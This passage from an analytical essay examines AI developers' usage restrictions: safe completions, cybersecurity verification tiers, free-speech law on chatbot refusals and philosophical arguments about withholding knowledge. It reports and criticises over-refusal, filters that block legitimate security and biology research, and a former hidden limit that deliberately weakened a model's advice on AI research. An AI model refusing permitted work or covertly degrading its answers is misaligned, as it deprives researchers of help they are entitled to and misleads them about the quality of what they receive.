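OpenAI compared its earlier model o3 with GPT-5, which it trained with the new method, safe completions. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use requests and much more helpful, and its remaining mistakes were less serious. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the method, because GPT-5 was also a newer model, but OpenAI reported the same pattern in controlled experiments. Human and automated judges also preferred the models trained with safe completions.

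Safe completions are still a content rule, because they restrict the text of the answer rather than what the user does with it. They are more precise than a ban on a whole subject, since the model can give the harmless part of an answer. But an attacker might collect the missing parts through a series of questions that each look harmless. Safe completions also can't help when a separate filter blocks the request before the model answers, as OpenAI's filter often did in the biology tests.

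Other researchers want to improve refusals instead of replacing them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that steers refusals toward an explanation and a constructive alternative, without changing which requests a model refuses. This would tell users more about what they can still do after a refusal, but it wouldn't reduce the number of mistaken refusals.

### Why attack and defense look alike in computer security

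Rules that depend on the text work especially badly in computer security, where defenders and attackers do much of the same work.

| Step | Defender's purpose | Attacker's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Search code for flaws | Learn what needs repair | Find a way in |
| Work out how to trigger a flaw | Judge how serious it is | Judge whether it is useful |
| Write code that triggers it | Confirm the flaw and test the repair | Prepare the break-in |
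| Repair the code | Close the flaw | None, although a published repair can reveal where the flaw was |
| Run the exploit on a live system | Test it with the owner's permission | Break in without permission |

In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI acknowledges that attack and defense often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. It concludes that neither restricting knowledge nor checking users is enough by itself, so it combines several safeguards.

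Defenders gain a lot from models that can do these steps well. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to identify 271 flaws that it fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had helped Mozilla find 22 security-sensitive bugs in version 148. The two figures don't measure how much better the newer model is, because Mozilla may have searched more thoroughly the second time. The internet company Cloudflare tested Mythos on its own live code. The model combined several minor bugs into a more serious attack and wrote code to check whether the attack worked. That code alone would give a filter little basis for distinguishing Cloudflare from an intruder.

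A filter can also block one step while allowing another that requires the same knowledge. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes the security expert Kate Moussouris, who says Fable 5 refused a security review but helped when researchers asked for repairs. Moussouris argues that defenders need a model to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and that a developer can't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

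Developers therefore have to allow some kinds of ordinary security work and restrict others. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets everyone use its generally available models to find flaws in their own code and repair known ones, but warns that filters may interrupt users who analyze malicious software or check whether an exploit works. A programmer without special access can thus learn that a flaw may exist but have trouble proving it. The same restriction makes attacks harder, because an unconfirmed flaw is also less useful to an intruder.

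In principle, a rule about actions suits cybersecurity better than a rule about content. OpenAI forbids "cyber abuse", which it defines as compromising an information system. The definition covers dual-use work if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorization or exceeds it. The rule therefore distinguishes Cloudflare from an intruder by their intent and authorization. But a model can't tell from the code whether the user is authorized, so OpenAI and Anthropic have both turned to rules based on who the user is.

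### Rules based on who is asking

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) justifies such rules by arguing that risk depends not only on the model but also on who uses it, what evidence of trustworthiness they provide and how much access they get. OpenAI wants to check users with clear, objective criteria and to automate the checks over time. In April 2026, it was expanding its program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

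Knowing who a user is also makes an action rule easier to enforce. A company can cut off a verified user who attacks someone, and the police know whom to look for. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's program with banks' checks on their customers. A bank confirms each customer's identity, learns what that customer's normal activity looks like, and looks more closely at risky customers. Helton points out that under similar rules, nobody can do offensive security research from an anonymous account.

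Anthropic's program has had three levels since October 2026, according to the company's *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI's program, now called Daybreak, has two levels.

| Level | Work it is meant for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Authorized break-in tests, developing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 people |
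| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 people |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, checking repairs | Organizations and adult individuals |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Advanced authorized security tests, controlled research on flaws | Organizations |

Under Anthropic's program, individuals have to show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Companies that want to test their own defenses at the Red Team level need proof of an established security program, such as a current certificate, and of their team's skill, such as professional qualifications or published research. A specialized testing firm can qualify if the main public catalog of security flaws has recently credited it with discovering one. A smaller firm without such a credit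 or accreditation needs at least two qualified testers and proof of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

These rules about who may use a model apply alongside rules about what users may do. Applicants who test their own organization's systems have to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage and attacks that shut down a service by overloading it. It generally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Verification in cybersecurity has no effect on the biology filters.

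### Who is left out

Neither company gives independent researchers the access meant for offensive work, though OpenAI acknowledges a few individual exceptions. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue, so an individual with only that approval gets no fewer refusals on them. Anthropic includes its newest Mythos model in Defense Access, which individuals can join, but not for developing exploits.

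Reviewing applications is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", because a company that reviews applications is making that decision. Objective criteria make the decision less arbitrary, but criteria such as belonging to an approved business still exclude competent people who work alone.

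Anthropic also says an organization may not qualify if its main business falls outside defense or if Anthropic can't confirm what the organization does. It considers the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or that a government could compel access to them. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

These reasons are understandable, but they concern an organization's situation rather than its conduct. A hospital's security team might fail the test because its government could demand access, even if the team has done nothing wrong. Such a team may also face more capable attackers than an approved company in a safer country does.

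Organizations without their own security staff often depend on outside firms, but approval for such a firm doesn't automatically cover work for its clients. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff use Claude and deliver only finished results, but it doesn't yet approve products that let clients give the model instructions. OpenAI doesn't allow approved users to extend Daybreak to customers and directs firms that want to do so to a separate partner program.

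*The safety penalty*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that the organization using a model, rather than its developer, should control the model's safeguards, so that a developer's change of policy can't disrupt the organization's defenses overnight. This would give defenders more reliable tools, but an attacker's organization could also turn the safeguards off. The developer would therefore still have to decide whom to trust with that control, unless the organization ran an open-weight model.

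Biologists have narrower options. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for eligible organizations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, so a scientist whose university has no agreement can't get access by proving their own qualifications. OpenAI considers each institution's safety and security controls and how it plans to use the models. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards make work difficult for some researchers with beneficial aims.

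Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan that gives cheaper access to laboratories led by a principal investigator (the scientist in charge) at an academic or nonprofit institution. Joining the plan doesn't by itself lift the limits on biology and chemistry.

Even scientists who win access may be unable to use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programs that offer AI models or computing power to academic and nonprofit researchers. Two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, run six of them. Most of the ten provide free or cheaper use rather than looser safeguards, though the sample includes the Life Sciences Verification Program. Lavinda expected many hidden requirements that only a university could meet but found just three in total. Nine programs stated at least one condition for joining, and five accepted only certain types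 of institution.

The terms had much less information about what happens after an award. Six programs didn't state how long access lasts, and seven reported nothing about use or results. In eight or nine programs, it was unclear whether a researcher could start the intended work without further action by their institution. The count is uncertain because Lavinda had an AI model code the documents twice, and the two passes often disagreed on this question. Because the count includes unclear cases, it doesn't mean that eight or nine programs blocked anyone.

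Lavinda also followed one award, a 25-person workspace that Lavinda administered at a US university. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda submitted a request limited to public or unrestricted research information and received an automatic ticket, but no substantive reply within 18 days. This is one researcher's experience at one university over a short period, and the university may have been working on an answer. Lavinda recommends that programs track how many awards lead to use and how long that takes, to find out how common such delays are.

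## Does free-speech law limit what a developer may refuse?

In the United States, a private company's refusal doesn't violate anyone's right to free speech, though a scientist who can't get verified access may feel censored. The First Amendment to the Constitution forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply the same ban to state and local governments but not to private companies. In 2020, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that YouTube had violated the amendment by restricting a conservative group's videos. By the same reasoning, Anthropic may decline to write an exploit that a user asks for.

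Other laws can still limit refusals. A developer that turns away customers because of their race could break civil rights law, and a business that loses access without warning may have a claim under its contract.

Free-speech law mostly affects developers by limiting government. A legislature can't freely order developers to answer or refuse a question, and officials can't privately threaten them to get the same result. How strong these limits are depends on whether the model, the user or the developer has a right that the government would infringe.

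### Does a model have a right to speak?

Few people argue that the model itself has a right to free speech. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a common argument against such a right: only a being that can fare well or badly can have rights of its own, only a conscious being can fare well or badly, and AI is not conscious. The last premise is uncertain because experts disagree about what consciousness requires. Some philosophers think it would be safer to grant AI systems rights in case they are conscious.

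A right to speak would need further support. The legal scholar James Garvey points out that people often speak from unconscious emotion, so he doesn't think a lack of reflection should disqualify machines from protection. Brown replies that people can still endorse or reject what they have said, even if they often don't, and doubts that AI systems can do this.

The law also gives rights to things that have no interests of their own, such as corporations, which have speech rights because these protect the people behind them. A model could have a right to speak for the same reason, but the case for it would then depend on the interests of users and developers. Even if a model had a full right to speak, this wouldn't help a user who wants an answer, because the right to speak includes the right to stay silent.

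### The user's right to receive information

The Supreme Court has long protected people who want to read or hear something. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, stresses that the senders included foreign governments, which may have had no speech rights in America. The addressees won because they had their own right to receive the material. A user could likewise have a right to receive a chatbot's answer even if the chatbot has no right to give it.

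In *AI + 1A* (2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold also puts listeners first, arguing that Americans are free to encounter ideas regardless of their source. Barthold warns in a later essay, *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), that if the amendment didn't cover AI answers, the government could forbid models to discuss immigration enforcement or the horrors of slavery.

But the right to receive information also applies only against the government. In *Virginia Pharmacy* (1976), the Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices because customers had a strong interest in the information. The Court also noted that freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker, and the pharmacists wanted to advertise. The right would therefore help a user if a state forbade an answer that OpenAI was ready to give, but not if OpenAI itself declined, because OpenAI would then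 not be a willing speaker.

Some philosophers interpret the right to free speech more broadly. Brown describes an argument that citizens need good information to govern themselves, so democratic governments may have a duty to improve the supply of information, for example by funding public media. Brown adds that this reasoning could justify laws that force chatbots to answer questions on controversial topics. An American law of that kind would still have to overcome any speech right the developer has.

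A strong right for listeners could also interfere with consumer protection. If every rule about a chatbot's words infringed its users' rights, a family could hardly ever sue over a dangerous product. Dobson Santiago would therefore protect the ideas and information in an answer, but not the way a company built the system, such as releasing it to children without an age check. The two are hard to separate in a chatbot. If a company designs one to keep lonely teenagers talking by writing manipulative messages, the design defect consists of the chatbot's words.

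### Have courts treated chatbot answers as speech?

The best-known ruling came in a suit by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a companion chatbot. Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot, argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's messages. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But according to Courthouse News, she wrote that the court was "not prepared to hold" that the messages were speech, and she left that question for later in the case.

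Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* explained that the judge had declined to decide whether the output is speech, although some accounts reported that she had ruled it is not. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her order.

Outside groups submitted briefs on both sides. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that a model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent, so its output shouldn't count as speech. EFF, a digital rights organization, replied that the output often reflects what people put into it, including the user's instructions. EFF accepted that governments can regulate chatbots if they tailor the rules to the harm. EFF's argument seems stronger for a speech a user drafts with a model's help than for a message the user did nothing to shape.

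Also in May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit over a ChatGPT answer that had falsely accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzlement. She gave several grounds, including that Walters could not show the degree of fault that the First Amendment requires in suits by public figures. She applied the same rules that courts use for newspapers, but she didn't decide whether ChatGPT's answers are speech.

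The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported her reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* concluded in July that courts had given no definitive guidance.

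All three suits are about answers a chatbot gave, not answers it withheld. They matter for refusals because legislatures would have much more freedom to order or forbid answers if courts decided that the answers are not speech.

### The developer's right to choose

Developers have the best claim to a free-speech right of their own, based on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large social networks could remove or demote users' posts. Trade associations for the networks challenged the laws as a whole. According to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, all nine justices agreed to send the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The Court therefore didn't finally decide whether either law was constitutional.

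A five-justice majority nevertheless explained how the lower courts should approach the question. Justice Elena Kagan wrote, in a passage that Reason quotes, that networks "produce their own distinctive compilations of expression" when they choose and arrange posts, much as newspaper editors do. A state may not interfere to promote its own idea of ideological balance, according to Justia's summary of *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024).

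If the same principle covers AI models, free-speech law protects refusals more than it limits them. A state that ordered Claude to write campaign speeches for every party would be interfering with Anthropic's choices. Barthold bases this argument on how developers select training data, set goals for the model and build filters. Brown also thinks a developer's decision to block some kinds of speech is arguably as expressive as a social network's.

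The Court did not address the kind of automation that chatbots rely on. Kagan's opinion did not cover feeds that respond only to a user's behavior. In a concurrence quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked what would follow if a platform's owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool determined what counted as hateful. It might then be unclear whether any human had made an expressive choice.

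Lower courts have since ruled differently on social media feeds. In 2024, a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. In August 2026, a California judge refused to block a law on personalized feeds for minors and described such feeds as a "mirror" of users' interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the decision as protecting only choices that enforce a platform's own published guidelines. On that reading, Anthropic has a strong claim to protection for its ban on codebreaking, because people at the company wrote the rule and built a filter to enforce it. The claim is weaker for a request blocked by mistake, since nobody decided to block it, and for a refusal that emerges from training without a written rule.

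Some rules also probably don't convey a message. Under an older test that Brown cites, conduct counts as expression only if the audience would understand it that way, and users may see a filter against sexual chats as an ordinary product feature. The Congressional Research Service lists precedents on both sides. Parade organizers may exclude marchers whose message they reject, but a state may require a shopping center to admit students who hand out pamphlets. A chatbot seems closer to the parade because its answers appear under the developer's name, whereas shoppers don't assume that the mall wrote the pamphlets.

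A developer that defends a refusal by claiming the model's answers as its own speech will find it harder to deny responsibility for a harmful answer. Federal law largely shields websites from liability for what their users post, but not for what they write themselves. In the TikTok case, the court let a mother sue over videos recommended to her daughter because it regarded the recommendations as TikTok's own speech.

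### When official pressure makes a refusal unconstitutional

A private refusal can become a constitutional problem if it results from government pressure. In the early 1960s, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers followed up, and a distributor stopped selling the books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court found that it had set up a system of informal censorship. The Free Speech Center's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* states the principle that the government may not do indirectly what it may not do directly.

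The Court unanimously confirmed this in 2024. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, had accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to drop it. According to the complaint, Vullo told executives at Lloyd's, an insurance market, that she would be less interested in Lloyd's other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held that Vullo could criticize the NRA and enforce insurance law, but could not threaten enforcement to suppress the NRA's advocacy, as SCOTUSblog reported.

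The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains that the justices had to assume the NRA's account was true because the lower court had dismissed the suit before anyone presented evidence. The NRA never got to prove its account, because *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* ended in another dismissal in 2025 after returning to the appeals court. The judges thought the law had been too unclear at the time of Vullo's actions to hold her personally liable.

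To decide whether an official coerced a company, courts consider how the official worded the request, what power the official had over the company, whether the company understood the request as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A developer can therefore consult officials about what to disclose or block and still make its own decision.

| Question | Suggests a private decision | Suggests unlawful pressure |
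|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the restriction? | The developer planned it before talking to officials | Officials supplied the rule or a list of subjects |
| What did officials say about a refusal to cooperate? | They gave advice and left the choice to the company | They mentioned investigations, contracts or export controls |
| What can they do to the company? | They offer expertise but don't regulate it | They decide on its licenses or government contracts |
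| Why did the company agree? | Its records show its own assessment of the risk | Its records show fear of retaliation |

By the time Anthropic banned codebreaking, it had reported cryptographic weaknesses to the government and had reportedly paused its own research at the NSA's request. The NSA was also considering limits on commercial users. An earlier government order, which had led Anthropic to disable Fable 5, also gave the company reason to take official wishes seriously.

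None of this shows that officials threatened Anthropic. The public record doesn't include what they told the company about its customers, and Anthropic had its own safety reasons for the ban. It has also sued the government in another dispute, so it doesn't always give way to the government. On the known facts, a claim of coercion would probably fail, but emails between the NSA and Anthropic could change that.

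If a cryptographer sued over Claude's refusal, a court might dismiss the case before the cryptographer saw those emails. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they couldn't show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them further harm. A user would likewise find it harder to trace a refusal to the government if the developer had good reasons of its own for refusing.

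The government's part is much clearer in Anthropic's Specialized Access for authorized attacks on critical systems, where government officials and Anthropic jointly review every application. If they rejected an applicant for criticizing the administration, the applicant could challenge a decision the government had helped make.

### What could the government itself forbid?

If Congress turned Anthropic's codebreaking ban into a law, the law would face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedent also concerns cryptography. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classed it as a munition and required an export license. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech.

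A panel of the appeals court agreed in 1999, holding that the licensing system was a prior restraint (a rule that stops speech before publication) and that it gave officials too much discretion without prompt court review. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules and the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein v. United States* doesn't bind other courts. But another federal appeals court also recognized source code as protected speech in 2000.

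A law can restrict protected speech and still be valid. Courts ask whether the law is content-based, meaning it depends on what someone says, or content-neutral, meaning it serves a purpose unrelated to the message. The government must show that a content-based law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few such laws survive. A content-neutral law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

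Code complicates this distinction because it both expresses ideas and does things. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the law targeted what the program did, not the ideas in it. Courts might uphold a ban on distributing a working exploit for the same reason. A ban on explaining a new method of factoring would be much harder to defend, since the explanation is aimed at human readers.

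Congress has more room to punish speech that helps a crime. The Constitution protects even calls for lawbreaking unless the speaker intends to cause imminent illegal acts and is likely to succeed, but instructions for committing a crime can receive less protection. After a murderer followed a manual for contract killers in the 1990s, an appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher, which had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals. Federal law also forbids people to teach bomb-making if they intend the lesson to serve a violent federal crime or know that the student plans one.

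These rules depend on intent or knowledge, which a developer seldom has about one user among millions. They fit a company that sells a model for writing ransomware much better than one whose chatbot answers an attacker's chemistry question. Developers' filters go far beyond what these laws require, because they block people whose intentions are innocent or unknown.

The government has occasionally tried to block dangerous technical knowledge before publication. In 1979, it persuaded a judge to block a magazine article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case within months because others had published similar information. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect that classifying AI research would face the same strict rule against prior restraints, which would require the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think a licensing system for releasing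 models is more likely to survive a legal challenge, partly because the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's parameters. Courts have not tested their view of parameters, and both authors support tighter control of AI.

Free-speech questions arise when a legislature requires developers to refuse a request. A Minnesota law that took effect on August 1, 2026, prohibits companies from letting users create realistic images that expose intimate body parts not shown in the original photo of an identifiable person. xAI sued, and a federal judge declined to suspend the law, mainly because the company had waited too long. An appeals court put the law on hold on October 2 while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court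 Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it doesn't reveal whether the judges regard such images as protected speech.

xAI's own policy already forbids undressing real people in images, so the company is defending its freedom to set the rule itself. Its main complaint is that the law is too broad. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) points out that the law has no exception for consent, so a woman could not have Grok change a photo of her in a sundress into one of her in a bikini. In 2020, Minnesota's highest court upheld a law against sharing intimate images without consent because it was narrow. A law with similar limits for AI would have a better chance.

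### Europe's Digital Services Act

European law gives users of some online services more protection against private restrictions. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information "without interference by public authority", so it too mainly restricts governments. But the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, also regulates companies. Article 14 requires a service to explain its restrictions clearly and to enforce them diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

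Article 14 applies to "intermediary services", such as web hosts, social networks and search engines, which transmit or store information that other people provide. A chatbot writes its own answers, and the Act has no separate category for chatbots. If Article 14 covered Claude, a biologist whose harmless question Anthropic's filter blocked could argue that the filter was disproportionate.

A lawyer could still argue that Article 14 covers chatbots, because a prompt is information that the user provides and the developer stores. Many chatbots also search the web. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly European users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well above the 45 million at which the strictest duties for search engines can apply. But even if that feature were treated as a search engine, Article 14 would not necessarily apply to every answer that ChatGPT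 refuses to write.

The Act clearly applies to a chatbot's output once it appears on a social network. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its platform. That case concerns too little restriction. As of late 2026, a person refused by a standalone chatbot has at best an uncertain claim under Article 14.

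### The test in human rights law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty from 1966, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds. Article 19 allows a government to restrict this freedom only if the restriction meets three conditions:

- **Legality:** a law sets out the restriction precisely enough for people to know what it forbids.
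- **Legitimacy:** the restriction protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- **Necessity:** the restriction is needed for that aim, and no milder measure would achieve it.

Governments are passing many laws that this test applies to. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) counted 71 new measures on false or harmful online information in 2025, up from 11 in 2016, and found that such measures increasingly hold platforms responsible as well as individual users. A developer may therefore refuse a request in one country because the law there requires the refusal, and the test then applies to that country's government.

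The treaty doesn't bind companies, but the United Nations expects them to respect human rights under principles it endorsed in 2011. In 2024, Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama of the Future of Free Speech, a think tank, used international standards to assess the content policies of major chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. They concluded that the policies went "significantly beyond the legitimate interests that justify speech restrictions", as Brown quotes them. They also found possible bias on some subjects, such as transgender athletes. Brown notes that they did not recommend government regulation.

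The test is too strict to apply to companies unchanged. A government that bans a subject leaves its citizens no lawful alternative, but a user refused by one model can try another. A company may also want to offer a chatbot for children that avoids subjects adults are free to discuss. The comparison between developers and governments becomes fairer as fewer models can do a given kind of work, because users then have fewer alternatives.

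Anthropic's rules on political content and OpenAI's approach to refusals have become less restrictive since 2024, but developers have tightened their limits on biology, computer security and cryptography. These subjects are easier to connect with public safety than a post about transgender athletes, so the new restrictions usually have a legitimate aim, though it is more doubtful that they are necessary.

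Anthropic's codebreaking ban largely meets the legality test because the company published the rule with examples, though the clause on mathematical problems is vague about borderline cases. The ban's aim, national security, is legitimate. It is weakest on necessity, because it has no end date or exception for verified researchers, and Anthropic hasn't explained why a milder rule would fail. The hidden limit on AI research in June 2026 failed the legality test because users couldn't tell when it applied to them. DeepSeek's bans on "vulgar" content and on anything that may upset another person would also fail it, because users can't predict what will upset someone they don't know.

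## Do usage restrictions harm free inquiry and open debate?

A refusal can be legal and still do harm. If Claude refuses to help a cryptographer, Anthropic does not violate anyone's right to free speech, but the cryptographer may miss a discovery that many other people would have used. Whether developers should accept such losses is a moral question. Philosophers debated when to restrict opinions and knowledge long before AI existed, though some of their arguments apply better than others to a company that declines to help.

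### Mill's case for open discussion

John Stuart Mill wrote the classic defense of open discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that silencing an opinion harms the people who disagree with it even more than those who hold it, because they lose the chance to correct a mistake or to understand the truth better. He gave four reasons for leaving opinions free:

- The opinion may be true, and people who silence it assume that they can't be wrong.
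- A false opinion often contains part of the truth, which people find only when opposing views meet.
- People who never hear an accepted opinion challenged hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it.
- In time, the opinion loses its meaning for them and stops affecting how they live.

Mill considered the objection that everyone, including governments, has to act on uncertain beliefs. He replied that we may act on a belief because other people have been free to refute it and have failed. He wrote that our best-supported beliefs rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Cryptographers follow the same principle when they publish their algorithms and trust the ones that survive attack. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to find new attacks makes this kind of testing harder.

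Developers usually block a request because they think the answer could do harm, and rarely because they think an opinion is false. Mill argued that whether an opinion is useful or harmful is "itself matter of opinion", so people need open discussion to judge harm too. This part of his argument applies well to AI companies. Anthropic, for example, loosened its biology filter after users complained about it.

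His other arguments apply less well. Mill defended opinions, while filters for biology and computer security mostly block instructions. A method for making a toxin isn't a position in a debate, and a developer withholds it because it might work, not because it might be false. The arguments about partial truth and prejudice are much stronger for politics and morals. Even there, Mill thought a government could punish someone for urging an assassination if an attempt followed and the two were probably connected.

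Mill's main concern was coercion, and a company that declines to write something doesn't coerce anyone. But he also denied that the public had any right to silence people, with or without the government's help, and he compared shutting people out of their livelihood to imprisoning them. His argument could therefore apply to a company's refusal if it did enough damage to the people refused.

### The case for limiting some knowledge

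The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The danger may lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, or in a general idea whose details a capable person can sometimes work out alone. Even learning that something is possible can help an attacker decide to try it. Bostrom also described attention hazards, which arise when someone points out especially dangerous information that is already public. This helps attackers see which of their many options are worth pursuing.

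A model that picks out the most promising facts can add to the danger even if every one of them is public. This attention hazard weakens the common complaint that filters withhold facts the user could find in a library. But restrictions can create such hazards too. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic findings but withheld the methods, they still let every rival know there was something to find. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary may infer that the secret is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

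Calling information hazardous also doesn't specify who is at risk. Bostrom's definition covers a company's risk that a competitor will learn its methods, and even a criminal's risk that the police will learn where he is. Anthropic's limit on AI research could therefore reduce a hazard to the public, to Anthropic's market position, or to both. Bostrom set out only to list the ways information can do harm, so anyone drawing conclusions about policy would first have to weigh these harms against the benefits of knowledge.

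In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher weighed the harms of research against the value of the knowledge it produces. His main example was research into whether innate differences between races or sexes explain unequal achievement. Kitcher argued that where prejudice is common, people will exaggerate any evidence for such differences and treat disadvantaged groups worse because of it, while evidence against the differences will do much less to improve how these groups are treated. The research is therefore likely to harm people who are already worse off, and Kitcher didn't think the value of the knowledge made up for that. He drew on John Stuart Mill's idea that the most important freedom is to pursue one's own good in one's own way, and argued that an appeal to freedom alone can't justify research that takes this freedom from some people.

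Kitcher concluded that scientists have a moral duty not to do such research, but he opposed banning it. He expected a ban to strengthen the prejudice by making people suspect that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth. His argument gives more support to a developer that declines to do harmful research itself than to one that tries to stop its customers from doing it.

The case for withholding a finding also depends on predicting how the public will react to it, and Mill would reply that people need open discussion to test such predictions. The case for withholding a biological weapon design requires less guesswork, because a dangerous virus spreads whatever people believe about it.

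### Is refusing to help the same as forbidding?

Developers can reply that they don't forbid any inquiry. A biologist whom Claude refuses can still read, run experiments and publish, as biologists did before chatbots existed. Freedom of inquiry protects people from interference, but it doesn't oblige anyone to help them. A professor may turn down a coauthor, for example, and a company may refuse to lend out its laboratory.

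The reply that users can look elsewhere is a good one in many ordinary cases. A student who can't get an answer about toxins from a chatbot can open a textbook. Letting developers restrict use is also a way to respect the people who build the models, who may have moral objections to helping with certain work.

But some restrictions do more than withhold help. OpenAI and xAI limit how customers use answers they already have, forbidding them to train competing models on them. A developer can also close a user's account over one forbidden task, which ends its help with every other task. Anthropic's former hidden limit on AI research went further by deliberately weakening the model's advice, which can leave a researcher worse off than a plain refusal.

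The comparison with a professor also depends on there being many professors, whereas only a few companies make the most capable models. These companies have begun to restrict the same subjects, such as new attacks on cryptography. Each can truthfully say that cryptographers may go elsewhere, but cryptographers have fewer alternatives each time another company adopts the same rule. Mathematicians whose work in number theory accidentally triggers the filters face the same problem.

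Refusals do more harm when researchers are competing. Suppose two engineers are looking for a cheaper way to train AI models. One works at Anthropic and uses its best model without the filter, while the other is at a university and keeps running into it. The university engineer has as much freedom as in 2020, but is now much more likely to finish second. Credit, grants and jobs usually go to whoever publishes first, so after losing a few times the engineer may give up on the subject. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that its restrictions leave the vast majority of coding and machine learning work unaffected. That is a fair answer to an app developer, but the filter targets the tasks that matter most to someone trying to catch up with Anthropic.

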